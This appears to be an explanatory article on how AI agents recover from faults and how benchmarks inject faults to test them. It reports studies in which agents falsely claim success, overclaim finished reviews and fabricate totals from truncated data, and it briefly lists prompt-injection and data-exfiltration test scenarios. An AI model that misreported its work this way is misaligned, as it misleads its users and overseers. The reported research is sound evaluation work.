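# Operational autonomy of AI agents: how self-maintenance and error recovery work and how they are tested

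## What it takes for an agent to run without people

An AI agent is a language model that works in a loop: it chooses an action, carries it out through software, reads the result and chooses again. An agent has operational autonomy to the extent that it keeps working for days or weeks without people. To do this, it has to notice faults and recover from them, keep its records through restarts, stay within its budget and act on time. Most agents have needed little of this because developers usually build them to attempt one task and then reset. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 435 works, describes agents that instead carry state from one session to the next: lists of open tasks, login credentials, permissions and commitments to outsiders. The survey also found that researchers have worked more on storing and retrieving that state than on repairing it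 once it goes wrong.

An agent is a model that runs tools in a loop until it meets a stop condition, according to *Stop Hand-Holding Your Coding Agent* (2026). The model itself only produces text. The ordinary code around it, called the harness, supplies its prompts and tools, stores its memory and starts it up. When the model's output contains a tool call, which is a request to outside software such as a database query or a payment, the harness passes on the request and returns the answer to the model. The model can take in only a limited amount of text at one time, called its context window and measured in tokens, or pieces of words. A run is one continuous attempt at a task or period of service. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, notes that evaluating an agent means evaluating the harness and the model together. The quality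 of the harness's restart routine, for example, can make a model look more or less reliable.

A small hypothetical online shop has an agent that reconciles its orders every night. At 2 a.m. the harness starts the model with a page of instructions and the notes from the night before. The agent queries the order database, downloads the payment company's list of charges, matches the orders against the charges, refunds any customer the shop has charged twice, and emails the owner a summary by 6 a.m. On a normal night, it makes about forty tool calls while the owner is asleep.

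The shop's agent needs two kinds of autonomy, and it could easily have one without the other. Autonomy over the task is the freedom to decide how to do it, such as whether to match orders by number or by amount, or how to interpret a half-refunded order. Operational autonomy is the capacity to keep the nightly service going. An agent could be excellent at matching and still stop for good on the first night that the payment company rejects its access key. A simple script that a watchdog program restarts after every crash has more operational autonomy but little freedom to decide how to do the task.

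In *The Seven Deadly Myths of "Autonomous Systems"*, Bradshaw, Hoffman and colleagues (2013) made a similar distinction for machines in general, between self-directedness, which is freedom from outside control, and self-sufficiency, which is the ability to take care of oneself. Giving a machine more freedom than it can handle is over-trust, and giving it less is under-reliance. As an example of under-reliance, they describe how NASA, worried about the cost of failure, had a sizeable team of engineers micromanage its early Mars rovers. They also stress that self-sufficiency always depends on the situation. A thermostat is self-sufficient in a home but would not be as an outdoor sensor in Antarctica.

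The claim that an agent "runs without people" is incomplete unless it states for how long, through which faults and with how much help. Operation is unattended when nobody checks or corrects the agent's actions before they take effect. An intervention is any human act that keeps a run going or corrects it after it has started. Such help is easy to undercount. If the owner's nephew restarts the program most mornings, each restart is an intervention and the agent depends on him, however well it does its task.

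### From fault to failure

Engineers had terms for these problems long before language models existed. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) gives a standard set of definitions. A failure is an event in which the service that users receive departs from correct service. An error is the part of the system's state that may lead to a failure. A fault is the actual or supposed cause of an error. A fault can be present without causing an error, and many errors never cause a failure.

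Suppose the tool that downloads the shop's charges fetches only the first 100 rows. This is a fault, and it lies dormant until the shop takes more than 100 payments in a day. When the shop takes 130, the fault becomes active and leaves the agent's working table 30 charges short, which is an error. The tool returns a plausible list and no error message, so the fault is hard to notice. An agent that compares the table with the day's takings will spot the gap and fetch the rest, which prevents a failure. Otherwise, the owner gets a summary that lists 30 paid orders as unpaid, which is a failure. If the shop's warehouse works from that summary, the wrong list becomes a fault in the warehouse's system, where it can lead to another error and failure.

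Whether something counts as a fault or a failure therefore depends on where the system's boundary is drawn. *An Introduction to Dependability* (Patterson, 2002) gives the example of a sector that a disk cannot read. This is a failure of the disk but only a fault for the storage array around it, which may still be able to supply the data. The boundary also affects blame. The 100-row limit is a defect in the agent if the system includes both the model and the harness, but an external problem if the system is the model alone.

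The meaning of "silent failure" has changed since 2004, when Avižienis and colleagues used it for a failure in which a system delivers nothing at all. With agents, it now means a failure whose warning never reaches a person in a form they can act on, which the older taxonomy would call an unsignalled failure.

In the same taxonomy, by Avižienis and colleagues, fault tolerance means that a system avoids failures in spite of faults, while maintenance requires someone or something from outside the system, such as a repairman. An agent gains operational autonomy as repairs move from maintenance to fault tolerance. But a system's fault tolerance is built for the kinds of fault its designers assumed, and it may do nothing against other kinds.

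### IBM's self-managing computers

In a March 2001 keynote, Paul Horn, IBM's head of research, proposed computers that manage themselves. He called the idea autonomic computing, after the part of the nervous system that regulates heartbeat and body temperature without conscious effort. In a manifesto that October, IBM argued that computing systems were becoming too complex for even skilled people to install, tune and maintain.

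Kephart and Chess (2003), in *The Vision of Autonomic Computing*, set out four aims for computer systems that manage themselves. Self-configuration means that components install and adjust themselves according to high-level policies. Self-optimisation is a continual search for better performance or lower cost. Self-healing covers the detection, diagnosis and repair of local faults, and self-protection covers defence against attacks and against failures that spread. In their example, an accounting system installs an upgrade of five modules, and minutes later its automatic tests find faulty output in three of them. The system goes back to the old version, and a diagnostic component analyses the logs, identifies the module responsible and sends a report to a software developer, who still has to write the fix. Self-healing in this design also relies on people for new fixes, since the system matches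 its diagnosis against known patches and alerts a human programmer if there are none.

All four aims rely on a control loop with four steps (monitor, analyse, plan and execute) that share a store of knowledge. For example, while monitoring at 2:10 a.m., the shop's agent might see that the payment company has answered its request with "authorisation expired". To analyse the problem, it tries the order database, which responds normally, so the network is working. Its notes show that access keys last 90 days and that the current one is 90 days old. Repeating the request would be useless, so the agent plans to obtain a new key, which the owner has given it permission to do, and it has ample time before 6 a.m. It executes the plan by obtaining the key, downloading the charges and recording the new expiry date in its notes. Then it monitors again to check that the list of charges has arrived and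 the totals agree.

In IBM's design, one part of the system looked after another part that did the work. *Generative AI for Self-Adaptive Systems* (2025) calls these the managing system and the managed system. In the shop, a single model does both jobs in the same context window, so confusion about orders can become confusion about the agent's own condition.

### What a language model adds, and what it costs

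A language model can deal with faults nobody foresaw. If the payment company renames the column "amount" to "gross_amount" overnight, a conventional script stops, and no library of known patches has an entry for the change. A model can read the new header, check a few rows against known orders and carry on, though it will not always do so. In *From Chatbot to Digital Colleague*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) note that a badly formatted action or one failed tool call could derail an early agent's whole run. They attribute newer systems' ability to recover to lasting workspaces with files, logs and checking procedures, which means that much of the improvement comes from the harness.

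One drawback of using an agent instead of a script is that its results vary. If nothing else has changed, a script that renewed the access key last quarter will renew it this quarter, but an agent may not, because a model's outputs differ from run to run. Anthropic warns that an agent might pass a task in one evaluation and fail it in the next, so testers need to count successes over many attempts.

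Agents also misreport what they have done, which damages a control loop more than the first problem does. Anthropic's guide gives the example of an agent that says it has booked a flight when the database holds no reservation. *MCAIR* (2026) defines a report as unfaithful if it claims or strongly implies that the agent completed the task but the record of the run does not support that conclusion. Each of these two conditions is a yes-or-no judgment. An honest admission of failure counts as faithful.

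Agents often claim to have finished work they haven't done. On AppWorld, a set of tasks in simulated personal apps where the test reads the databases directly, *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) found that false claims of success made up 75.8% of failures among agent designs that explicitly signal completion. Easier tasks had higher rates of false success because agents claimed to be done after barely looking, which is a concern for routine nightly jobs. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) tested agents on review work with planted defects. In 67.9% of runs, they left at least one required file unread. Depending on the model, 59–96% of the incomplete runs ended in a misleading report, which either claimed a full review or did not mention the gap. Neither experiment tested agents over weeks of service, but both are relevant to it, because an agent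 that writes "refund sent" in its notes without sending the refund gives the next day's run false information to start from.

Having a second model check an agent's work helps only partly. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* reports that model judges took an agent's confident wording as evidence of success. An Anthropic engineer who built a harness for coding sessions of several hours found that agents praised their own mediocre work and that a separate checking agent was easier to make sceptical. In early runs, though, the checker would find real problems and still approve the work. *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems. The AAM/5C Model* (2026) argues for a stricter separation, in which fixed code validates each plan before anything executes it. For the shop, that could be a rule that blocks any refund without two matching charges. As in 2004, a fixed rule guards only against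 what its author thought of.

### Availability and the time before anyone notices

Engineers often sum up a service's dependability as its availability, the share of time for which it works. AWS's *Understanding availability*, a guide from Amazon's cloud-computing business, gives the usual formula:

availability = mean time between failures / (mean time between failures + mean time to repair)

Patterson notes that, strictly, the first quantity should be the mean time *to* failure, since the time between two failures includes the repair. Suppose the service works for 100 hours on average before it fails. If repair takes one hour, availability is 100/101, or 99.0%. If it takes ten hours, availability is 100/110, or 90.9%. Over a 30-day month, the service would be down for about 7 hours in the first case and about 65 in the second.

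The repair itself may be easy even if the repair time is ten hours, because AWS counts the time to detection as part of the time to repair. If the shop's agent breaks down at 2 a.m., the owner discovers it at 11 and the fix takes until noon, the repair time is ten hours, though the fix took only one. An agent that detected the failure at once and needed the same hour for the fix would bring the service back to 99.0% availability. So would an agent that still took ten hours to repair but failed a tenth as often, once every 1,000 hours. Candea, Cutler and Fox (2004), in *Improving Availability with Recursive Microreboots*, argue from this equivalence that designers should concentrate on fast recovery. They add that repair times are far easier to measure than long intervals between failures. *Recovery-Oriented Computing (ROC)*, an overview of the research project behind their work, credits the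 US telephone system with 99.999% availability, or about five minutes of downtime a year. It holds that no service can reach that level if humans must take part in every operational decision.

The formula treats a service as either working or not, so it needs care when applied to agents. Avižienis and colleagues define an outage to include any period of incorrect service. If the shop's agent emails a wrong summary every morning for two weeks, the service has been down for two weeks, even though a server uptime monitor would record 100%. An average also doesn't show when downtime occurs. A nightly service can miss its deadline because of ten minutes of downtime at 5:55 a.m., yet be unaffected by nine hours of downtime after breakfast.

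Both terms of the formula depend on what the agent can do. Repair time depends on noticing that something has gone wrong and recovering, whether by trying again, finding another route or repairing the cause. It also depends on surviving interruptions. If the server restarts at 3 a.m., the agent has to work out which refunds it has already sent. The time between failures depends on upkeep, because software ages as it runs. Avižienis and colleagues list leaking memory, corrupted data and fragmented storage among the causes, and an agent's notes can also become outdated. The agent must budget, because if it has used up its month's tokens by the 20th, it does nothing for the last ten days. It must also work on time, because a summary delivered at 9 a.m. is late even if it is correct. Finally, it must stay on course. Anthropic observed that models tend to lose coherence on long tasks as the context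 window fills, and an agent that has drifted may, on its fortieth night, apply a refund rule that the owner never wrote.

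## How test environments inject faults

Most agent benchmarks run on tools that always work, so their scores contain no information about recovery. Suppose two agents can do the shop's nightly reconciliation. When the usual download tool fails, one switches to the payment company's daily report and the other gives up. On working tools, both earn the same score. In service, the success rate is

success = (1 − q) × s₀ + q × s₁

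where q is the share of runs that meet a fault, s₀ is the success rate without faults and s₁ is the success rate with them. Say both agents have an s₀ of 95% and one night in five brings a fault. If s₁ is 90% for the first agent and 20% for the second, they succeed on 94% and 80% of nights. A benchmark with working tools measures only s₀.

Testers cause faults on purpose, a practice called fault injection, because waiting for faults to occur naturally is slow and two agents would rarely face the same ones. Netflix brought the practice to live internet services under the name chaos engineering.

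### Building a test

The tester needs a task that the agent can finish by more than one route. If the shop's download tool breaks permanently, the agent needs another source for the same figures. Without one, the best it can do is stop and report the failure, which tests its honesty but not its recovery. The tester must also know the right answer (130 charges with two duplicates, for example) and that the agent can reach it when there is no fault. *SSCBench* (He, Dong and colleagues, 2026) ran an agent under a fault only if it had first solved the same task without one.

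The tester places a layer of code, the injector, between the model and its tools. The injector can return an error without running the tool, or run the tool and alter the result. The difference matters when a call changes something, such as issuing a refund. If the injector blocks the refund and reports a timeout, the agent should send it again, but if the refund went through before the timeout, sending it again pays the customer twice. *AgentFaultBench* (Sachin Gupta, 2026) puts an injector around a real installation of GitLab, a system for managing software projects, and uses both kinds of fault.

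Testers must specify what kind of fault occurs, when it occurs and how long it lasts. For example, they would specify that the first request for charges and every later one return an expired-login error, rather than just that the payment service is unreliable. *AgentFaultBench* includes a five-second rate limit, which an agent can wait out, and a permission that disappears partway through the task, which prevents the agent from fully completing it. Testers can also kill the agent's own process to test whether it can restart.

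If the injector chooses faults at random, it needs a fixed seed, a starting number that makes it draw the same sequence every time. The agent can still behave differently between runs, and one extra call early in a run shifts every later draw onto a different request. Tying the fault to a named call, such as the first request for charges, avoids this. The injector should also log each fault where the system under test cannot read it. *When Agentic Executions Fail* (2026), which tests methods for diagnosing faults, removes every injection marker from the records before a method receives them.

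Each task also needs fault-free runs for comparison, including some with the injector in place but idle, since the extra layer could disturb the tools. Iannillo, Owotogbe and colleagues (2026), in *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults*, ran their agents with no injector, an idle one and an active one. Finally, the tester compares the end state (the records and files the agent leaves behind) with the known right answer, rather than relying on the agent's own report, because agents often falsely claim success.

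### ReliabilityBench

Aayush Gupta (2025), in *ReliabilityBench*, describes fault injection formally. A fault is a triple

F = (p, effect, recovery)

where p is the probability of injecting it, "effect" is the changed response that the agent receives, and "recovery" states whether a retry can succeed. A fault profile lists the faults in use and their probabilities at a chosen intensity λ:

Λ(λ) = {(Fᵢ, pᵢ(λ))}, with Σ pᵢ(λ) ≈ λ

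At the medium level, λ = 0.2, the actual setting is a fault on 17.5% of tool calls. A quarter of these faults are timeouts, so any one call has a 0.175 × 0.25 = 4.4% chance of timing out. The light and heavy settings are 7.5% and 27.5%. The main fault types come from familiar problems in online services:

| Category | Fault | Real-world source |
|---|---|---|
| Network | Transient timeout | A spike in response times |
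| Network | Connection reset | A load balancer, which shares traffic among servers |
| Rate limit | Soft limit | A "too many requests" reply |
| Rate limit | Hard limit | A suspended account |
| Data | Partial response | A truncated reply |
| Data | Schema drift | A mismatch between software versions |
| Data | Stale data | An outdated cache |
| Data | Empty response | A search with no results |

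A retry can clear either network fault or a soft rate limit, but not a hard rate limit. The published algorithm does not quite match this scheme. It makes a new random draw on every call and keeps no record of earlier faults, so a supposedly permanent fault can vanish when the agent tries again. It also returns an error message for faults labeled recoverable by retry and an altered result for the rest. Taken literally, it would return altered data for a suspended account instead of a refusal. If a test ties a fault's persistence to its visibility, testers cannot tell which one caused an agent's trouble.

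The benchmark has simulated tools for scheduling, travel, customer support and online shopping. Its scoring function takes the state before and after the run and returns 1 or 0. In one task, the agent must book Bob the cheapest flight from London to Paris, and the database lists one at 500 and one at 300. The run passes if the reservations table has a confirmed booking for Bob on the cheaper flight, whatever steps the agent took.

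Gupta ran 1,280 episodes with Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o, both now old models. For Gemini, rewording the instructions lowered the success rate from 96.9% to 88.1%, and combining rewording with faults lowered it to 84.0%. The experiment also compared two agent designs, ReAct, which alternates reasoning with actions, and Reflexion, which adds a step for reflecting on failures. ReAct recovered from 38 of 47 faults (80.9%) and Reflexion from 35 of 52 (67.3%). This 14-point gap is only suggestive, because its 95% interval, treating faults as independent, runs from about 3 points in Reflexion's favour to 31 in ReAct's.

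The comparison of fault types is weaker still. Of the 80 episodes in each condition, 79 succeeded with timeouts alone, 78 with partial responses, 77 with a mixture of faults and 75 with rate limits. Gupta concludes that rate limits do the most damage, but they caused only two more failures than the mixture.

### AgentCheck

*AgentCheck* (Mazumder and Lia, 2026) presents a tool for developers who want to find out why their own agent failed and whether a fix works. AgentCheck connects to the agent's tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for linking models to outside software. The agent first does the task with its real tools while AgentCheck records every response. The agent then repeats the task, and AgentCheck replays the recorded responses with exactly one altered. If the altered response leads the agent to make a call that is not in the recording, that call goes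 to the live tool, so the comparison is tightly controlled only until the two runs diverge.

The developer can then add a fix and run the agent a third time against the same fault. In one example, the agent called a tool to validate a scheduling rule. The call timed out, but the agent still reported that the rule was valid. With a wrapper that retried timed-out calls, the agent received the tool's actual result and passed. AgentCheck marks a fix as confirmed if every previously failed check now passes. Mazumder and Lia warn that a confirmed fix covers one fault in one scenario and does not certify the agent as robust.

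The tool comes with 120 scenarios, ten for each of 12 fault types. The last column gives the average number passed by five agents:

| Fault | To pass, the agent must | Mean passes out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Timeout | Admit the failure and invent nothing | 8.6 |
| Server error | Report it and invent nothing | 9.4 |
| Permission denied | Report it and not work around it | 8.8 |
| Schema drift | Notice the changed fields | 10.0 |
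| Stale data | Flag doubt about the date | 5.0 |
| Contradictory data | Acknowledge the conflict | 5.2 |
| Answer to a different question | Notice the mismatch | 4.6 |
| Empty result | Treat it as missing data | 4.2 |
| Instruction hidden in a result | Ignore it | 10.0 |
| Instruction hidden in a tool's description | Ignore it | 9.2 |
| False claim | Not repeat it | 9.8 |
| Request to send data to an attacker | Not send it | 7.8 |

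The best agent, built on DeepSeek V4 Pro, passed 105 of the 120 scenarios, and the weakest, built on Llama 3.3 70B, passed 77. Both agents resisted most of the attacks, which make up the last four fault types, so these totals understate the difference in how they handle ordinary breakdowns. On the other eight types, the DeepSeek agent passed 68 of 80 scenarios and the Llama agent passed 39.

A pass in AgentCheck can also mean something different from a pass in ReliabilityBench. An agent that reports a timeout and stops will pass in AgentCheck, even though the shop would still have no 6 a.m. summary. ReliabilityBench would fail the agent for not reaching the goal. A fix for one fault may not help with another. In trials on the Llama agent, automatic retries raised its passes on timeouts from 3 to 10 out of 10, while its passes on stale data went from 4 to 3.

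### Design choices that change the result

Test environments can inject faults into real or simulated tools. In a simulated file system, "permission denied" may be fixed text that the agent can't clear by changing permissions. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford, 2026) used a real operating system. One model recovered correctly from this fault 9.7% of the time, and 81.9% of the time when agents were allowed to change file permissions. But real systems also have accidental faults. In *AgentFaultBench*, infrastructure problems cut short 61 of 1,944 planned runs. Sachin Gupta compared recovery advice with a neutral reminder for GPT-4.1 and found a difference of +1.06 percentage points among pairs of runs with known outcomes. Depending on how the missing runs would have ended, the difference across all planned pairs could be anywhere from −4.63 to +11.11 points.

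When a test alters a single response, as in AgentCheck, a tester can trace the change in the agent's behaviour to that alteration. But real faults often occur together. An outage at the payment company could take down both the shop's download tool and the daily report that serves as its backup. An agent that can handle either fault alone may have no way to finish the task when both occur, so single-fault scores are weak evidence of how it would handle such an outage.

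**Faults per step or per task.** A 10% fault rate can apply to each task or to each step. If it applies to each task, nine runs in ten have no fault. If faults occur independently at each step with probability p, the chance of at least one in n steps is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. At 10% per step, this is 65% for ten steps and 98.5% for the shop's forty nightly calls. Long tasks therefore meet more faults under a per-step rate, as do careful agents that make extra calls to check their work. In ReliabilityBench, ReAct averaged 2.1 calls on scheduling tasks and 5.4 on travel tasks. At a fault rate of 17.5% per call, the chance of at least one fault is roughly 33% in scheduling and 65% in travel. An agent could therefore score lower on travel because it met more faults, even if it handled them equally well.

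A fault tied to a particular call never fires if the agent doesn't make that call. In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (Kraishan, 2026), two faults tied to particular tools fired in only 71% and 74% of runs. Including runs where no fault fired makes the fault's effect look smaller. Iannillo and colleagues found that 55 of their 450 runs had received no fault, and excluding them raised the measured drop in score from 60% to 67%. But exclusion also discards runs in which the agent avoided the broken tool by taking a sound alternative route. A tester should report results with and without the runs where no fault fired, along with the number of faults that did.

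**Random variation can be mistaken for the effect of a fault.** Kraishan found that two fault-free runs of the same task ended in the same state only 63.3% of the time. So if 60% of faulted runs match a fault-free run, the fault may have had almost no effect. Setting the model's temperature, which controls the randomness of its output, to zero removes some of this variation. Chen, Qian and colleagues (2026) did this for single-turn requests in *Noise Floor Audit for Agent Benchmarks* and found that only 0.7–2.7% of items changed between pass and fail over ten reruns. Harmless rewording of the requests produced 11 to 58 times as much variation.

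AgentCheck also ran its agents at temperature zero, yet its Llama agent passed 8 of 10 server-error scenarios when agents were compared and 5 of 10 in the baseline for testing fixes. A gain of three passes after a fix would therefore be weak evidence that the fix worked. Researchers usually repeat runs to account for this variation. *How Do Hardware Faults Manifest Differently in LLM Agents?* (2026), which corrupts the model's weights, used 8–13 clean runs and 15–25 faulted runs for each task.

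Language models can grade behaviour that is hard to check with a rule in code, but how closely they agree depends heavily on the question. Kaynar and colleagues measured agreement between two model judges with kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.58 when the judges sorted runs into types of behaviour and 0.91 when they compared final answers with the known truth. Judges can also mistake the presence of a fault for a failure by the agent. In a study by He and colleagues, one judge wrongly flagged 16 of 20 faulted runs in which the agent had not relied on the false information. It flagged 5 of 32 clean runs.

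Checks written in code give consistent results, but they cover only what their author chose to check. In *AgentFaultBench*, 318 of 1,879 runs with known outcomes left the files and issues in the correct state but failed the full requirements, mostly because the agent had skipped required reading. A check of the end state alone would have passed all 318. A second, separately written checker gave the same results on all 1,879 runs. But both checkers used the same saved observations, so a recording error could have made both wrong.

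He et al. suppressed changes to airline reservations while the tool still reported success. In 101 of 141 runs, the agent relied on the false report. It had seen the unchanged reservation beforehand in only 17 of those 101 runs, so most of these failures were not cases of ignoring available evidence. In another 27 it saw the reservation afterwards, and in 57 it never did. He et al. recommend reporting separately whether an agent prevented an error, later revised its belief, or repaired the consequences. For example, if the shop's agent emails a wrong summary and corrects the figures in its notes the next night but never tells the owner, it has revised its belief without repairing the consequences.

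## Noticing that something has gone wrong

Noticing a fault and repairing it are separate abilities, and a test that scores only the end result doesn't measure them separately. An agent can miss a fault and still finish its job, or notice one at once and have no way to fix it. Agents are good at noticing loud faults, which produce an error message, such as the payment company's "authorisation expired". They are much worse at noticing quiet faults, which return a plausible but wrong or incomplete result with no error message, such as a list of charges that stops at 100 rows.

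### Loud and quiet faults in the same tasks

Kraishan injected both kinds into 24 tasks from the Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard, a benchmark with simulated services such as travel booking, share trading and a file system. A typical task has five user requests. In each faulted run, a fault affected one call, and all later calls worked normally. Three types of fault were loud: a timeout, a missing tool, and an error that rejected a parameter as if it had been renamed. In the quiet fault, the call succeeded but the injector altered the result, for example by changing a number by 20–60% or dropping an item from a list.

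Six models attempted every task twice under each fault and twice without a fault. Two of them repeated the whole set with an extra instruction, for a total of 1,920 trials. A separate model read one tool call from each trial, its result and what the agent wrote next. Without knowing whether there had been a fault, this judge decided whether the agent had treated the result as a problem. It agreed with Kraishan's labels on 85.9% of the 92 trials that both labelled.

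| Condition | Agent treated the result as a problem | Same end state as a fault-free run |
|---|---|---|
| No fault | 26.8% | 63.3% |
| Timeout | 91.6% | 59.6% |
| Missing tool | 91.2% | 39.9% |
| Renamed parameter | 91.2% | 59.2% |
| Plausible wrong value | 58.8% | 60.4% |

Agents noticed the three loud faults at almost the same rate, 91.3% overall, even though each fault calls for a different response (retrying, finding another tool, or rewording the call). The rate for wrong values was 32 percentage points lower. Timing does not explain the gap, since timeouts and wrong values both occurred at a median of the second step.

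Even 58.8% is a generous figure. Agents also reported a problem in 26.8% of fault-free trials in which the call had succeeded, so some of the apparent detections are probably false alarms that coincided with a real fault. If agents raise false alarms at the same rate whether or not there is a fault, the share of faults they really detect, d, follows from

reported rate = 0.268 + (1 − 0.268) × d

This gives about 88% for loud faults and 44% for wrong values.

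Kraishan also tried the obvious remedy, an extra instruction to check after every tool call that the result was what the agent expected. Two versions of Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, were given this instruction. Detection rose by 0.6 points for one and 2.5 for the other, both small enough to be due to chance. Detection of wrong values fell from 60.6% to 59.6%.

A check that the harness enforces may work better than one the prompt asks for. In *When Tools Lie*, Jegatheesan and Lihinikaduarachchi (2026) corrupted one tool result in each of 31 maths problems. Claude Haiku 4.5 solved 72.4% of them and the larger Claude Sonnet 5 solved 81.5%. When the harness intercepted the first answer and made the model reconsider before resubmitting, both solved 100%. When the models could choose whether to call an independent reviewer, they did so in only 7 of 54 corrupted trials. The 100% probably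 overstates how well enforced checking would work in real use, because the models could do most of these calculations without a tool. The corruption also affected only one call, so in 11 of the 55 trials with enforced checking, the agent got the true value by repeating the call.

### Whether noticing leads to recovery

Kraishan's six models formed three pairs, one each from the Claude, DeepSeek and Qwen families. In each pair, only one model reasoned at length before acting. The reasoning models' rate of noticing faults was 9.3 percentage points lower, but their rate of changing their next action was 10.4 points higher. Their recovery rate was about the same, at 2.4 points lower (95% interval from 9.3 lower to 4.5 higher). Most of the difference in noticing came from the Qwen pair, where the gap was 16.6 points.

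Other experiments suggest that reasoning helps. When Kaynar and colleagues stopped their agents from reasoning before each action, fabricated answers rose from 17.3% to 25.6% of runs. In *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, Yang, Song and colleagues (2026) planted plausible false facts in web search results. Two Qwen models repeated them in 76% and 82% of cases, while their reasoning versions did so in 58% and 63%. These results may conflict with Kraishan's partly because the studies used different measures. Kraishan's judge relied on what the agent wrote after the call, so an agent that noticed a fault but didn't mention it was counted as having missed it. The other two groups graded final answers. Kraishan compared only three pairs of models, so the result is weak grounds for avoiding reasoning models, but it is a reason not to assume they are safer.

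Kraishan measured recovery by checking whether a faulted run ended in exactly the same state as a fault-free run of the same model on the same task. The baseline is how often fault-free runs matched each other, which was 63.3% overall and ranged from 41.7% for three of the models to 84.4% for Claude without reasoning. Timeouts lowered the match rate by less than four percentage points from this baseline, which is within ordinary variation. Of the four faults, only the missing tool clearly reduced recovery.

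Wrong values hardly changed the end state either, although agents missed them in 41% of trials. This is only partly reassuring, because the measure covers the files and bookings that the agent leaves behind but not what the agent tells the user. The shop's agent could misread the day's takings, issue the right refunds and still email the owner a false total.

Agents recovered in 55.6% of trials where they noticed the fault and 55.7% of trials where they didn't. This comparison may hide a benefit from noticing, because wrong values are the hardest fault to notice but also one of the least damaging to the end state. Among trials with the same type of fault, the odds of recovery were about 1.5 times as high when the agent noticed. When Kraishan also adjusted for differences between models, the ratio fell to 1.3, small enough that chance could explain it.

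### Why truncated data leads to fabricated answers

Kaynar and colleagues examined agents' final answers using RetryRealistic, a testbed that gives an agent real files, databases, a local web server and a restricted command line. The testbed has nine types of fault and 30 tasks, each with an alternative route to the answer. Some faults clear on half of all retries and the others never clear. Four agents completed 2,100 runs with faults. A model judge compared each final answer with the known truth and classed it as correct, fabricated (a specific wrong or unsupported result stated as fact) or an honest failure, which includes giving no result.

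DeepSeek-V4 was correct in 67.6% of runs and fabricated in 5.5%. Claude Haiku 4.5 recovered nearly as often, at 62.9%, but fabricated in 19.0%. The two older Llama 3.1 models did worse: the larger was correct in 33.0% and fabricated in 18.7%, and the smaller was correct in 18.9% and fabricated in 25.9%. The type of fault mattered even more than the model:

| Fault | Fabricated | Honest failure | Correct |
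|---|---|---|---|
| Partial data | 38.3% | 22.2% | 39.5% |
| Malformed output | 16.4% | 28.1% | 55.6% |
| Permission denied | 15.3% | 78.1% | 6.6% |
| Timeout | 14.7% | 25.3% | 60.0% |
| Network error | 13.9% | 27.8% | 58.3% |
| Login required | 13.2% | 53.4% | 33.3% |
| Script error | 11.1% | 33.3% | 55.6% |
| File not found | 11.1% | 30.3% | 58.6% |
| Database locked | 6.1% | 38.6% | 55.3% |

Among the runs that did not end correctly, agents fabricated in 63% of those with partial data and 16% of those with a denied permission. The 63% figure is probably too low, because the partial-data fault changed nothing in 84 of the 307 runs where it fired, for instance when the tool had returned only a single row.

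In one run, the agent had to add up revenue, but the tool returned only half of the rows. The agent reported "total revenue across all rows: 32000.00", when the true total was $48,750. It had correctly added the rows it received, but it had no evidence that these were all the rows. Nothing in a truncated list marks it as truncated, so to catch the problem the agent would have needed information from outside the list, such as a row count or last month's total. A refused request, by contrast, returns no figures, so the agent would have to make up any total it reported.

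Kaynar and colleagues tested this explanation by interrupting the same tool calls in the same way and changing only the response the agent received. Agents fabricated in 35.2% of runs when they received misleading partial data and in 16.0% when they received a refusal. The gap appeared in all four models, though it was small for the smaller Llama (37% against 33%).

Fabrication seems to come more often from accepting faulty data early than from many failed attempts. Agents that retried a visibly failing call three or more times fabricated in 7.0% of runs, compared with 20.7% for those that retried at most once. However, the number of retries partly depends on the type of fault, since a truncated result never visibly fails and those runs therefore tend to fall in the low-retry group. More direct evidence is that agents repeated the call at most once in 91% of runs where the data came back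 partial or malformed. Kaynar and colleagues use the term "silent ingestion" for this pattern, in which the agent accepts faulty data the first time it receives it and builds its answer on it.

This is also why telling agents to be honest has a limited effect. Instructing them never to invent values cut fabrication from 15% to 6% of runs when the fault was a denied permission. When the fault was partial data, the instruction didn't reduce fabrication (38% of runs without it, 40% with it), because it doesn't help an agent that hasn't detected that data is missing.

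### Checking answers against tool outputs

Kaynar and colleagues then added a monitor, built from ordinary code and a second model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, which is stronger than any of the four agents. Once an error has appeared, the second model reviews each further step and may send the agent advice, at most five times per run. An early version also asked the second model whether the final answer was a fabrication. It rejected 39 correct answers and 46 wrong ones, so the researchers replaced that question with a series of narrower checks:

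1. Code extracts the main values from the answer. If there are none to check, the monitor asks the agent to restate its result.
2. If the answer is a sum, average or count, code recalculates it from the rows that the agent retrieved and rejects a mismatch.
3. For other answers, code searches the tool outputs for the stated values and rejects the answer if none of them appears.
4. The second model checks only that the answer addresses the question the task asked.

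Each rejection includes an instruction on what to correct. The agent may then revise its answer once, so a mistaken rejection does not necessarily ruin a good run.

With the monitor, correct answers rose from 45.6% to 56.3% of runs and fabricated ones fell from 17.3% to 10.8%. Some of this gain may come from the stronger model's advice during the run rather than from the final checks. Claude Haiku 4.5 fabricated less, but its share of correct answers also fell by 5.7 points. The monitor adds an average of 6.4 model calls to a run of 11 steps.

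The $32,000 total would pass all four checks because it is a clear figure, equals the sum of the retrieved rows, and answers the right question. If the agent had added the same rows up to $38,000, the second check would have caught the mistake. When the data was partial, the monitor reduced fabrication only from 38.3% to 32.1%. It never acted in 224 of 324 such runs, because no error had appeared to trigger it.

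Catching a quiet fault takes evidence from outside the suspect result. Dip, Ouyang and Motlhabi (2026), in *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures*, have the harness obtain it by sending the same service extra queries. For a count of records that meet conditions A and B, their system, SilentGuard, tests whether

N(A and B) + N(A and not B) = N(A)

Suppose the shop took 130 charges yesterday and customers disputed three of them. The agent asks for the number of disputed charges but gets the name of the filter slightly wrong, and the payment service ignores the filter and returns 130. The harness then asks for the undisputed charges and again gets 130. The two counts should add up to the total of 130, as the correct counts of 3 and 127 do, so the harness can tell that something is wrong. The check misses any fault that changes all three counts in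 a way that still adds up.

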